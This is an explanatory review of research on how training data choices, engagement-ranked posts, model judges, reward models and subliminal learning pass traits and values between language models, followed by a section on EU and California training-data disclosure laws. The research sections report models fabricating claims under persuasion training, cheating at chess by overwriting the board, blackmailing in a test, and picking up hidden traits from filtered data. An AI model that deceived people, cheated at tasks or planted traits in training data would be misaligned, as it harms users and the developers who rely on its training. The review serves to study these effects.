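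The choice of training text can still change what a model endorses. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B on political text from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's xAI. The copies then debated politics with simulated users. The Wikipedia copy adopted left-wing users' positions more often than right-wing users', by 13.1 percentage points, while the Grokipedia copy adopted right-wing users' positions more often, by 1.2 points. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found a correlation of 0.88 between the stances in training data and those that models expressed, though it covered only eight policy issues. Neither study tested posts chosen for engagement.

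### What does an engagement ranking promote?

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited the Twitter feeds of 806 American users in February 2023. Twitter ranked posts by how likely a user was to engage with them, for example by replying, retweeting or lingering. For each person, the team collected the first ten tweets in this ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Each person then rated the tweets from both lists in random order, so differences between people can't explain the results.

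The ranked tweets expressed anger that was 0.47 standard deviations higher (a measure of how much ratings vary). Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75. The ranked tweets were also 0.24 standard deviations more partisan and 0.24 more hostile to the reader's political opponents.

Users rated the ranked tweets only slightly higher overall than the chronological ones (0.06 standard deviations), and they rated the ranked political tweets lower (−0.18). The researchers also built a third list from the tweets each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side.

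The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The ranking also influenced the chronological list, since people often follow accounts they first saw in the ranked feed. The audit therefore probably understates the ranking's long-term effect on what people see.

### The "brain rot" experiment

Milli and colleagues studied readers. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) instead trained four small chat models on posts from a collection of a million public tweets. Their "junk" posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes combined. Their control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement at all. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens.

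The team trained each model on its posts three times, then on 5,000 ordinary instructions with answers to restore its ability to follow instructions. For comparison, the team gave the original models only the instruction training. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, the most affected model. All scores are out of 100.

| Test | No posts | Control posts | Junk posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
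| Science questions, answered step by step | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Finding and combining facts in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Compliance with harmful requests (AdvBench risk) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Machiavellianism | 17.8 | 23.7 | 33.0 |

The first two rows show lost skills. When the junk-trained model got a science question wrong, it had usually answered without working through the problem first. The other rows are more relevant to values. The most striking change is in the psychopathy score, which rose from 2.2 to 75.7, but training on the control posts, which nobody had liked or shared, produced about half of that rise.

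The psychopathy score also moved erratically. When the team mixed junk and control posts, accuracy on the science questions fell steadily as the share of junk rose, but the psychopathy score was 39.7 with no junk, 29.4 with half junk and 74.1 with 80% junk. In a second experiment, where GPT-4o-mini sorted posts by quality regardless of popularity, the score was 9.3 with 80% junk and 46.1 with 100%. Because replacing a fifth of the data moved the score by 37 points, a single comparison between two training runs is weak evidence.

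The other three models don't show a similar jump. Training on junk posts instead of control posts raised the psychopathy score from 0.3 to 1.1 in Qwen2.5 7B, from 0.8 to 2.1 in Qwen3 4B, and from 4.4 to 12.2 in the tiny Qwen2.5 0.5B. On average across the four models, junk posts raised all three "dark" traits, but the psychopathy average depends heavily on Llama.

The results for harmful requests were more consistent. All four models complied more after training on junk posts than after training on control posts, on both of the team's safety tests. The difference on AdvBench ranged from 1.2 points in Qwen2.5 7B to 20.8 in Llama.

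### Did popularity cause the change?

The junk posts were both shorter and more popular than the control posts, so Xing and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment for each difference separately. They compared short posts with long ones, and posts that had more than 500 reactions with posts that had none.

Post length accounted for most of the loss of refusals. AdvBench risk was 89.8 after training on short posts and 61.2 after training on long ones, a gap of 28.6 points. The gap between popular and ignored posts was only 6.4 points. Popularity mattered more for reasoning, where it lowered accuracy by 16.6 points, compared with 10.0 for length. The team didn't report personality scores for this comparison, so it doesn't show whether popularity or brevity raised Llama's psychopathy score.

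The control posts are an odd baseline too. Only 1.3% of the tweets in the collection were longer than 100 tokens, and 14.1% of the control posts were exact duplicates, compared with 5.1% of the junk posts. Xing and colleagues also trained Llama on ordinary web pages and on a random sample of tweets, which is a better baseline.

| Llama 3 8B trained on | Science questions | Long texts | AdvBench risk |
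| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No posts | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Junk tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Random tweets produced about four fifths of the rise in AdvBench risk, and even web pages produced half of it. Selecting for short, popular posts added another 5.7 points. The selection had a larger effect on the science questions, where it lowered scores by nearly ten points more than random tweets did. So it harmed the model's ability to answer science questions more clearly than it changed what the model would refuse.

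Popularity also isn't the same as a high position in a feed. Twitter ranked posts separately for each user, while a post's likes depend partly on how many followers its author has. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly written post can become popular because an influential account published it. The junk posts did share some of the negative tone that Milli and colleagues found in the ranked feed. On a scale from 0 to 1, a classifier scored them at an average of 0.175 for negative sentiment, compared with 0.058 for the control posts. A more direct test would be to train one model on tweets from people's ranked feeds and another on tweets from the same people's chronological feeds.

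### Does the psychopathy score measure a disposition?

The personality scores come from TRAIT, a multiple-choice test for language models. Each score is the share of properly formatted answers in which the model picks an option typical of the trait (*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, 2026).

Personality tests for language models have a poor record. *ActTraitBench* (2026) cites studies in which models agreed with contradictory statements about themselves, or gave different answers when researchers repeated the test. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) argues that questionnaires written for people misrepresent how models behave.

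Xing and colleagues reply that TRAIT tests behavior, because the model has to choose what to do in a concrete situation rather than describe itself. This answers part of the criticism, but choosing from a list is still different from giving advice in a conversation.

A loss of skill could also distort the score. If half of the options are typical of the trait, a model that answers at random will score about 50. Random answers might therefore explain a rise from 2.2 to 39.7, but not a rise to 75.7. They would also have lowered Llama's conscientiousness score, which was 89.8 after junk posts and 89.5 after control posts. The junk-trained model therefore seems to have favored the callous options, though a general change of character would probably have affected conscientiousness too.

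The results for Qwen3 4B are a reason not to take the scores at face value. After training on junk posts, its psychopathy score fell from 21.5 to 2.1 and its conscientiousness score rose from 53.1 to 90.6. The posts are unlikely to have improved the model's character. The original model may have had trouble with the test.

Even a real change in a model's TRAIT score may hold only in some contexts. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* describes a model that learned an invented word during training. It normally scored low on all three dark traits, but it scored near the top of the scale when the word appeared in its instructions. One score therefore doesn't establish a stable disposition.

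### Repair attempts and related experiments

Xing and colleagues tried to repair the junk-trained Llama in several ways. Asking it to criticize and revise its own answers made its reasoning worse. Criticism from GPT-4o-mini helped, but it also supplied a stronger model's reasoning. Further training on clean web pages or on the control posts helped less than training on more instructions.

The team increased the number of instruction examples from 5,000 to 50,000, so that they contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk posts. The best repaired models still scored 17.3 points below the original on the science questions and 9 points below it on long texts, and their AdvBench risk was 17.4 points higher.

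Xing and colleagues conclude that the damage is deeply internalized. That is plausible for reasoning but less convincing for refusals, because the repairs used general instructions rather than examples of turning down harmful requests. The model being repaired had also lost some performance simply from further training, as the control model had. The team didn't report whether any repair lowered the psychopathy score.

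There appears to be no direct replication. In the closest independent experiment, *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the larger Qwen2.5-14B on posts from Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where AI agents write and vote. The model's score on a test of resistance to common misconceptions fell from 36.6 to 18.7 after the heaviest training. Training on an equal amount of Reddit data instead lowered it to 21.4.

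The team also had another model judge how well aligned the answers were. The original model scored 93.1. After light, medium and heavy training, the models trained on Moltbook scored 90.6, 80.0 and 92.5, and those trained on Reddit scored 92.5, 75.0 and 86.9, so more training didn't consistently lower the scores. The experiment suggests that social media text in general can make a model less truthful, but it didn't compare popular posts with unpopular ones.

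### What if a model trains on approval directly?

A model trained on popular posts learns from approval only indirectly, because the likes went to other people's writing. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), by contrast, an audience judged the model's own writing on the task it was learning, so a tactic that pleased the audience became more common in the model's next version. Reward models can pass on their preferences in the same direct way.

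El and Zou had Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. Each model wrote two versions of each item, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The model then trained on the version most of them preferred. This is one round of the best-of-two selection described in the earlier analysis of chosen data. A second method also trained the model to predict the simulated people's comments.

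The training produced modest gains. After training with the second method, Qwen's social media posts beat the original model's 57.5% of the time. Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56.2% of 925 choices. The table shows how often GPT-4o found a problem in each model's writing before and after training with the second method.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deceptive sales pitch | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
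| Populist language in a campaign statement | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Unsupported numbers in a campaign statement | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Unsupported numbers in a social media post | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in a social media post | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

El and Zou describe the biggest change as a 188.6% increase in disinformation. Qwen's rate rose from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. The check counted only numbers that weren't in the source, such as a death toll of 80 where the article said at least 78. Such errors matter, but "disinformation" usually means much more than that. Llama's rate fell on the same measure.

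The results also depended on the audience. In one version, El and Zou described the simulated people by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, instead of by short biographies. Populist language and deceptive pitches still increased on average, but unsupported numbers in campaign statements didn't, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

Models also deceive others without being trained on approval. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) classified 12.6% of 2,583 emails between AI agents in a simulated market as misaligned, mostly because of false claims. El and Zou's comparison with the original models is therefore essential. But they tested each trained model only on the kind of writing it was trained on, so they couldn't show that any change extended to other tasks.

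Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, came closer to testing this. They trained Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials, where the models were supposed to use only the evidence on record. The reward depended almost entirely on how much the model raised a simulated juror's belief that the defendant was guilty. When the juror was skeptical, training increased the number of claims the models invented from about one per trial to more than six.

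The habit carried over to two tasks the models hadn't trained on: persuading a buyer to view a house and giving a patient nutrition advice. On those tasks, Qwen3-8B's fabrications more than doubled. This result meets more of the definition of a learned value than the Twitter experiment does, although all three tasks involve persuasion.

Part of the change, however, was a loss of skill. As training went on, the models became worse at recognizing that their invented claims were false, even when the researchers asked about them outside the argument. The models also made more mistakes when the researchers put them back in the prosecutor's role and told them to answer truthfully. Wei, Desai and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrications were deception and others were honest errors.

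## What is passed on when the labeler is an earlier language model?

El and Zou simulated all their voters and customers with GPT-4o-mini, so a language model, rather than people, chose the texts that the new models learned from. Developers often deliberately use a model in place of human annotators because it compares answers faster and more cheaply.

An earlier model can influence a later one through its *judgments*, the scores or choices it gives when a developer asks which answer is better. It can also do so through *selection*, when its scores are used to decide which texts stay in a dataset, as a Llama model's ratings were for FineWeb-Edu. If the earlier model wrote the texts, they contain *statistical traces* of its training and instructions, some of which no reader would notice. One dataset can combine all three, but a filter that works on one may not work on another.

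### How a model's scores become preference data

*UltraFeedback* (2023) describes a large dataset of GPT-4's judgments of answers from language models. Each request comes with four answers. GPT-4 assigned detailed ratings to all four together and an overall rating to each one separately.

Suppose GPT-4 scores four answers 8, 7, 5 and 5. They form six pairs, five of which have a clear winner. Developers can train a reward model on those five pairs to score each winner above the loser, usually with the Bradley–Terry rule described earlier. They can also skip the reward model and use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which raises the new model's probability of writing the winner relative to the loser. Both methods treat the answer GPT-4 scored higher as the better one.

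*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) lists several faults that earlier studies found in language models used as judges. The judges react to the order of the answers and the phrasing of the prompt, give long answers too much credit, and favor writing that resembles their own. In one experiment, the researchers told the judge to pick the response that "better reflects your inner preferences" and to ignore position. They named the responses M and I, asked twice with the order reversed, and averaged the two results.

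Reversing the order of the answers helps with position bias because that bias depends on where an answer appears. It can't correct a bias toward length, because the longer answer is still longer when it comes second. A reward model trained on many labels with this bias will learn to score longer answers higher.

Even so, model judges can be a good substitute for people. A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback agreed with human choices 66.8% of the time on average across four benchmarks, over 6 percentage points more often than the open-source reward models it was compared with. Adding other open datasets raised agreement by 4.2 points with UltraFeedback's detailed ratings and 3.1 with its overall ratings. Only a much larger, unreleased reward model from Meta did better. *UltraFeedback* suggests that scoring four answers side by side kept GPT-4's standards consistent. But a judge that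 agrees with people on average can still have a consistent bias, and a new model trained on its labels learns that bias too.

### Do judges favor their relatives?

When one model is trained on another's outputs, the first is the *student* and the second is the *teacher*. *Preference Leakage* (2025) examines what happens when a student's judge is also its teacher, or is a model related to its teacher. In the main experiment, each judge was clearly biased toward its own student. The bias was larger for smaller students and especially hard to detect on subjective questions.

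Using several judges is essential to this design. If they all preferred the same student, that student might be better. But quality can't explain why each judge prefers its own student. Suppose people would split evenly between two students, while each judge picks its own student's answer 60% of the time. A developer who uses only one judge would see that judge's student win 60–40, and the other judge would reverse the result.

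Part of the cause may be that related models find the same texts probable. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used judge models that scored each text by how probable they found it. They gave the judges different favorite animals, but most of each score was the same whichever judge gave it. When judge and student came from the same base model, this shared part correlated at 0.98 or more with the student's probabilities. Such a judge mostly rewards a student for writing what it would probably have written anyway. This effect may be weaker for a judge that gives its verdict in words.

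### What a reward model inherits from its base model

Developers usually build a reward model by taking an existing language model and training it further on preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the original model's leanings survive this training.

They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. In earlier work, they had compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

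The new study tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. It compared how the models ranked two categories of words from psychologists' lists. *Agency* words cover individual goals (success, skills, freedom), and *communion* words cover relationships (love, family, friendship). For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

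The reversal rules out the possibility that the models simply score certain words highly whatever the question. Words about authority, loyalty and sanctity failed this check because the gap between the two families ran in the same direction for both kinds of question. The agency preference is only relative. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens of a Llama-based model still included more communion words (3.67) than agency words (2.33), compared with 5 communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based model.

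To find the source, Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that small Llama and Gemma models gave to 82 of the words. They found the same split in the chat versions and in the versions that had only had pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, so the difference existed before any reward model did.

To find the largest differences without choosing the words in advance, they treated the gap between two models as a reward. The last section on mathematics showed that preference training multiplies a model's probabilities by an exponential of the reward. Working backward, the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities is the reward that would turn one into the other. But this ratio can be huge for junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so the team weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

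½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. If Gemma gives a word 10% and Llama gives it 40%, the score is 0.25 × log 4, or about 0.35. A junk token with a probability of one in a billion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama has a larger ratio between the two probabilities but scores only 0.000003. Among more than 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" scored highest, and "Love" came second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families, and the gap generally widened with size.

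Finally, the team trained its own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data reduced the final gap, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen, which leaned toward communion even more than Gemma's, still differed from the Llama and Gemma models after 100,000 pairs. Another team's reward models showed a wide gap after more than 630,000 pairs, although that team used a training method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

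These tests show that a reward model's rankings depend on its base model as well as on preference data. The base model can therefore affect a chatbot both as the model that training starts from and through the reward. The tests only covered one-word answers, so they don't show that a chatbot trained with a Llama-based reward model would give more individualistic advice.

### Subliminal learning

A reward model starts with its base model's weights, so we expect it to inherit something from that model. In 2025, Alex Cloud, a research fellow at Anthropic, and colleagues reported a stranger kind of inheritance, which they called *subliminal learning*. Their study later appeared in *Nature*.

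Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* describes an experiment in which researchers made a teacher model favor owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers then named the owl as its favorite animal. When the teachers were models that gave malicious answers, their students became more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

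Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the animal experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told the teacher that it loved a certain animal, collected 10,000 number lists, and discarded any containing anything except three-digit numbers and separators. The student never saw the instruction about the animal. When the animal was a wolf, the share of the student's answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% with Qwen's standard opening instruction, and reached 97.9% with an instruction that called the model ChatGPT.

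Cloud compares a network to pins joined by strings: pulling one string toward its place in the teacher moves others too. A simplified calculation makes this more exact. Let the teacher and student start from the same weights, and let δ be the change that gave the teacher its trait. For an input x, the two models' outputs then differ by about J(x)δ, where J(x) records how the output responds to a small change in each weight. One small training step toward the teacher's output changes the student's weights by

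Δ = η J(x)ᵀ J(x) δ

where η is the step size. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

δ · Δ = η |J(x)δ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever x is about. If the teacher acquired δ in one small step toward praising owls, a student that learns the teacher's numbers also moves toward praising owls, or at worst doesn't move. The calculation applies to small steps and doesn't show how much of the trait the student picks up. It also depends on the teacher and student sharing a starting point, because the same change to the weights can have an entirely different effect in another network.

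Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that the filtering missed meaningful references to the traits. Cloud replies that even the model that generated the numbers does no better than chance at identifying which trait they came from.

### How fragile is the effect?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA, a training method that saves computation by keeping a model's weights fixed and training small matrices added to them. The effect peaked at a medium matrix size and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in only 12.9% after the researchers removed the standard opening instruction it had seen during training.

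Calling the effect an artifact now looks too strong. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found it in a small model, Pythia-160M, when they trained all its weights.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also tested whether the teacher and student must share a base model for transfer to occur. Cloud's team had found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. The 2026 paper tried three animals in each direction between Qwen and OLMo, a family of open models, and found no transfer either. With an OLMo teacher that favored dogs, for example, the Qwen student chose dogs 5.2% of the time after training, down from 10.1% before.

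Tang and colleagues used models that shared only part of their history. They counted the runs in which a student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column gives the median increase in those runs only.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
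| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these rates were well above chance, so transfer doesn't require a shared base model, but without one it is usually rare and weak. In Pythia, the strongest cases of transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

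Transfer also depends on the type of training. Developers sometimes train a student on the teacher's full list of probabilities for the next word, not just on the words it chose. With this method, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs with the same base model, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This is easier to explain than learning from numbers, because the probabilities included those for animal names. Transfer fell sharply when the team excluded those names in a related experiment.

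### A preference, or only a word?

Experiments that test whether a model favors an animal can't easily distinguish a preference for owls from a tendency to mention them. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that studies of preference transfer have used teachers that liked the trait, so the student might have picked up only the concept. Kim and Choi found some support for this. When they told judges to hate an animal instead of loving it, the judges' preferences for larger or smaller numbers stayed largely the same. The attitude still made some difference to the students, with transfer appearing in five of six settings for "love", three for "hate" and two for a neutral mention.

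Other traits are harder to reduce to a single word. For *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student with the same base model on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, while a control student trained on the base model's answers scored 26.6%. In another test, the teacher replied in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on numbers the teacher generated replied in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names.

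The result closest to a learned value involved chess. Dubiński and colleagues altered a teacher model's internal activity so that it tried to cheat in every game against a chess program, for instance by overwriting the board. Students trained on number lists it generated tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the cheating trait. This is a change in behavior, though in only one task. The researchers chose settings that strengthened transfer, and they say their results show that transfer can happen but don't estimate how often it does.

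### Judges and selectors that write nothing

In all these experiments, the teacher supplied the text or the probabilities. Magistrali and colleagues instead had the student write the numbers and used a biased judge only to choose among them. For each prompt, a neutral Qwen model wrote five lists. A second copy of Qwen, told that it loved cats, scored each list by how much that instruction raised the list's probability. The highest-scoring list became the winner and the lowest-scoring list the loser.

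The team trained one student on these pairs and another on the same pairs with winner and loser swapped. The first gave cats a higher probability than the second on 82% of questions, where 50% would mean no effect. The figure was 96% for lions but only 52% for pandas. When the judge instead stated its choice in words, as judges usually do, the figures for cats, lions and pandas were 0%, 12% and 34%, so its labels didn't push students in the intended direction. A judge with a more deeply trained bias did better for lions and pandas but not for cats.

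Kim and Choi tested a more common kind of training, in which the student makes eight attempts at a task and is trained toward the ones a judge scores highly. They compared pairs of students whose judges favored different animals. The student's preference moved toward its judge's animal in 17 of 46 usable settings. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and they rarely changed which animal a student named. The effect disappeared when Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges disagreed. They detected no transfer from judges of another model family, or from larger judges of either family.

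They then replaced the judges' preference for animals with one for rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, students had shifted in six of twelve settings, four toward the judge's preference and two away from it. The students were small, with under 2 billion parameters, and the judges scored texts by probability instead of giving grades, so the experiment doesn't measure the risk from an ordinary judge such as GPT-4.

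Selection can also work on text that neither the judge nor the student wrote. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) applies a method that picks from existing human-readable preference pairs. The method measures how strongly a small OLMo model favors the winning answer in each pair, with and without a hidden instruction such as "Your sole purpose is to deliver maximum suffering to others." The pairs where the instruction makes the most difference go into the dataset, with their text and labels unchanged.

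Students trained on the selected pairs showed more of the intended trait than students trained on random pairs. The effect also appeared in four models unrelated to the one that selected the pairs, whereas most transfer through numbers does not reach unrelated models. Tang and colleagues note that ordinary text can carry a wider range of meaning than numbers, and different models may respond to that meaning in similar ways.

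Selecting training data can give a model a trait without a teacher that has it. For *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) generated lists of truly random numbers and calculated which ones would push a model toward naming a given animal. By leaving selected numbers out of training, they changed the model's stated favorite animal. The numbers that worked differed between models, even those made by the same recipe with different random seeds. Long and Paulo call the work preliminary and don't know why the method works.

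### What can filtering remove?

A developer who has the answers and the labels can correct some biased judgments by balancing the lengths of winning and losing answers, using an unrelated judge, or reversing suspect labels, as Movva and colleagues did with LMArena's votes. These methods work for biases the developer has thought to look for, but nobody reading Magistrali's number lists would have guessed that the labels favored cats.

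Filtering the finished dataset can't undo selection, because the skew comes from what is missing, and each remaining item may be harmless. The developer needs the original pool so they can draw a random sample or select again with another ranker.

Statistical traces are hard to remove from text, but they are spread unevenly through it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compared how probable each token was for a teacher with a trait and for a neutral one. Five tokens per text accounted for 67% of the total difference when the trait was a preference for owls and 71% when it was giving malicious answers. Earlier work had found that leaving such tokens out of training mostly stops the trait from transferring. But finding them this way requires versions of the teacher with and without the trait, which a developer who downloads a dataset doesn't have.

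Changing the teacher may work better. Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* traced two traits of its Gemini models: doubting that the year was 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. The team took Gemini 3 Flash before its chat training and trained it on 10,000 requests from the data for Olmo 3, a newer OLMo model. Both traits appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but they largely did not when the team used Olmo's original answers to the same requests.

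The team then traced the doubts about the date to the 734 requests for which an answer mentioned a date, and the blackmail to the 540 for which an answer involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to either set of requests with Olmo's removed the corresponding trait. Deleting the requests instead had almost no effect, apparently because Gemini's other answers still taught enough of the same behavior.

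Google DeepMind argues that this wasn't subliminal learning, because the two Gemini models started from different weights. Tang's results make that argument less conclusive, though a simpler explanation is that the remaining answers still showed mild signs of the traits. A third trait, negative emotion when a user keeps telling the model it is wrong, hardly depended on the teacher.

Developers commonly train their models on answers from other developers' models. Olmo comes from an American nonprofit, but its original training answers came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, made by the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. When the Google team used answers from two other Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, the students' scores moved toward those models' scores. A developer who switches teacher models to remove one habit may therefore introduce another.

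## What do dataset records and disclosure laws reveal?

Google DeepMind's researchers could swap Gemini's answers for Olmo's because Olmo's training data is public. To trace a ranker's influence on a dataset, a reader would need to know which ranker selected each item, the query, date and rank, and which items it left out.

### What dataset builders record

The best-known format for such records is the *datasheet*, a list of questions for a dataset's makers that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. The questions cover how and when the makers collected the data and, if they sampled it from a larger set, how they chose the sample. They could honestly answer "Top results from an image search, 2019", from which a reader would learn that a ranker was involved, but nothing about any particular item.

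Documentation is often missing or wrong even on much simpler matters, such as licenses. In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit datasets, examined more than 1,800 text datasets. It found that popular hosting sites omitted the license more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) also cites a study in which only 44.2% of models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face had a model card, the usual description page.

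Tiny Images, the withdrawn image collection, had a much better record of the search engines that ranked its images. Fergus, Torralba and Freeman's *Tiny Images Dataset* describes a metadata file that gives the search engine, ranking and results page for each of the 79 million images, and an index that links the images to the nouns the team searched for. Such a record lets researchers check how label accuracy falls further down the results, as the team did by hand for a small sample. The description doesn't list every field, so it is unclear whether the file includes the date of each search. It also doesn't mention where the team searched from or which images they discarded.

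Common Crawl publishes each host's link scores, the number of addresses it had on record there, and the number it fetched. Ostendorff combined these records with a list of every page in a crawl that had passed a quality filter called GneissWeb. Any fetched page missing from the list must have failed, so Ostendorff could calculate the share of each host's fetched pages that passed.

Text datasets rarely allow this because, as Ostendorff notes, their makers typically leave out the low-scoring pages, so the full range of scores is missing. Much of the study therefore relied on newly extracting and scoring pages from about 0.25% of one crawl's files.

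Link scores are easier to recover if a dataset keeps each page's address. Hosts' ranks change slowly, with correlations of at least 0.85 between rankings up to 15 months apart, so even an approximate date is useful. But someone who knows only that a model's text came from "Common Crawl" can't look up the scores without the page addresses.

### What the EU and California require

Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind any generative AI system released to Californians since 2022 (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 3111*).

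| Subject | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crawlers | Names, purposes and behavior of the developer's own crawlers, and the collection period | No separate item |
| Sources | Names of large public datasets; the top 10% of crawled domains by amount of content | Sources or owners of the datasets; whether the developer bought or licensed them |
| User data | Whether the developer used data from its AI models or other services, and which services | Whether the data includes personal or aggregate consumer information |
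| Model-generated data | Names of the models that produced it, if they are on the market, and information about any others | Whether the developer used synthetic data |
| Ranking and filtering | General approach to choosing part of a large public dataset; measures against illegal content | Whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data |

Neither law requires a developer to name the ranker that selected its data. Judging by the National Law Review's summary, California's law apparently lets a developer answer the disclosure item on data processing with little more than "yes".

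The EU template deliberately leaves out most filtering. Developers must describe how they remove illegal content, but the instructions for that item exclude "data selection practices" meant to make a model more capable. The European Commission says it wanted to keep "the precise manner in which providers curate the data" confidential. Developers therefore don't have to report a quality classifier under that item, even if it discards nine tenths of the web's text. A developer that used only part of Common Crawl must still describe in general how it chose that part, though "we filtered for quality" might be enough.

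Under the rules, a model whose feedback trains a new model through reinforcement learning counts as a source of synthetic data, and the developer must name it if that feedback model is on the market. But the template doesn't appear to require developers to name a model that only rates web pages for a filter, as Llama did for FineWeb-Edu.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces both laws partly to academics who wanted an equivalent of nutrition labels for AI. That may help explain the gap, since a nutrition label lists what is in the food, not how the manufacturer chose the ingredients.

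The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

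xAI sued to block AB 2013, California's training data transparency law, and a federal court refused to block it in March 2026. xAI appealed, and CAIDP, in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, expected the appeals court to rule later that year.

### What developers have published

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues could find only four EU summaries, plus a similar document from Microsoft that wasn't labeled as one. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website run by the Dublin group where two of them work, listed 80. It also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary and had none. (One summary can cover several models, so these figures don't give an exact rate of missing documents.)

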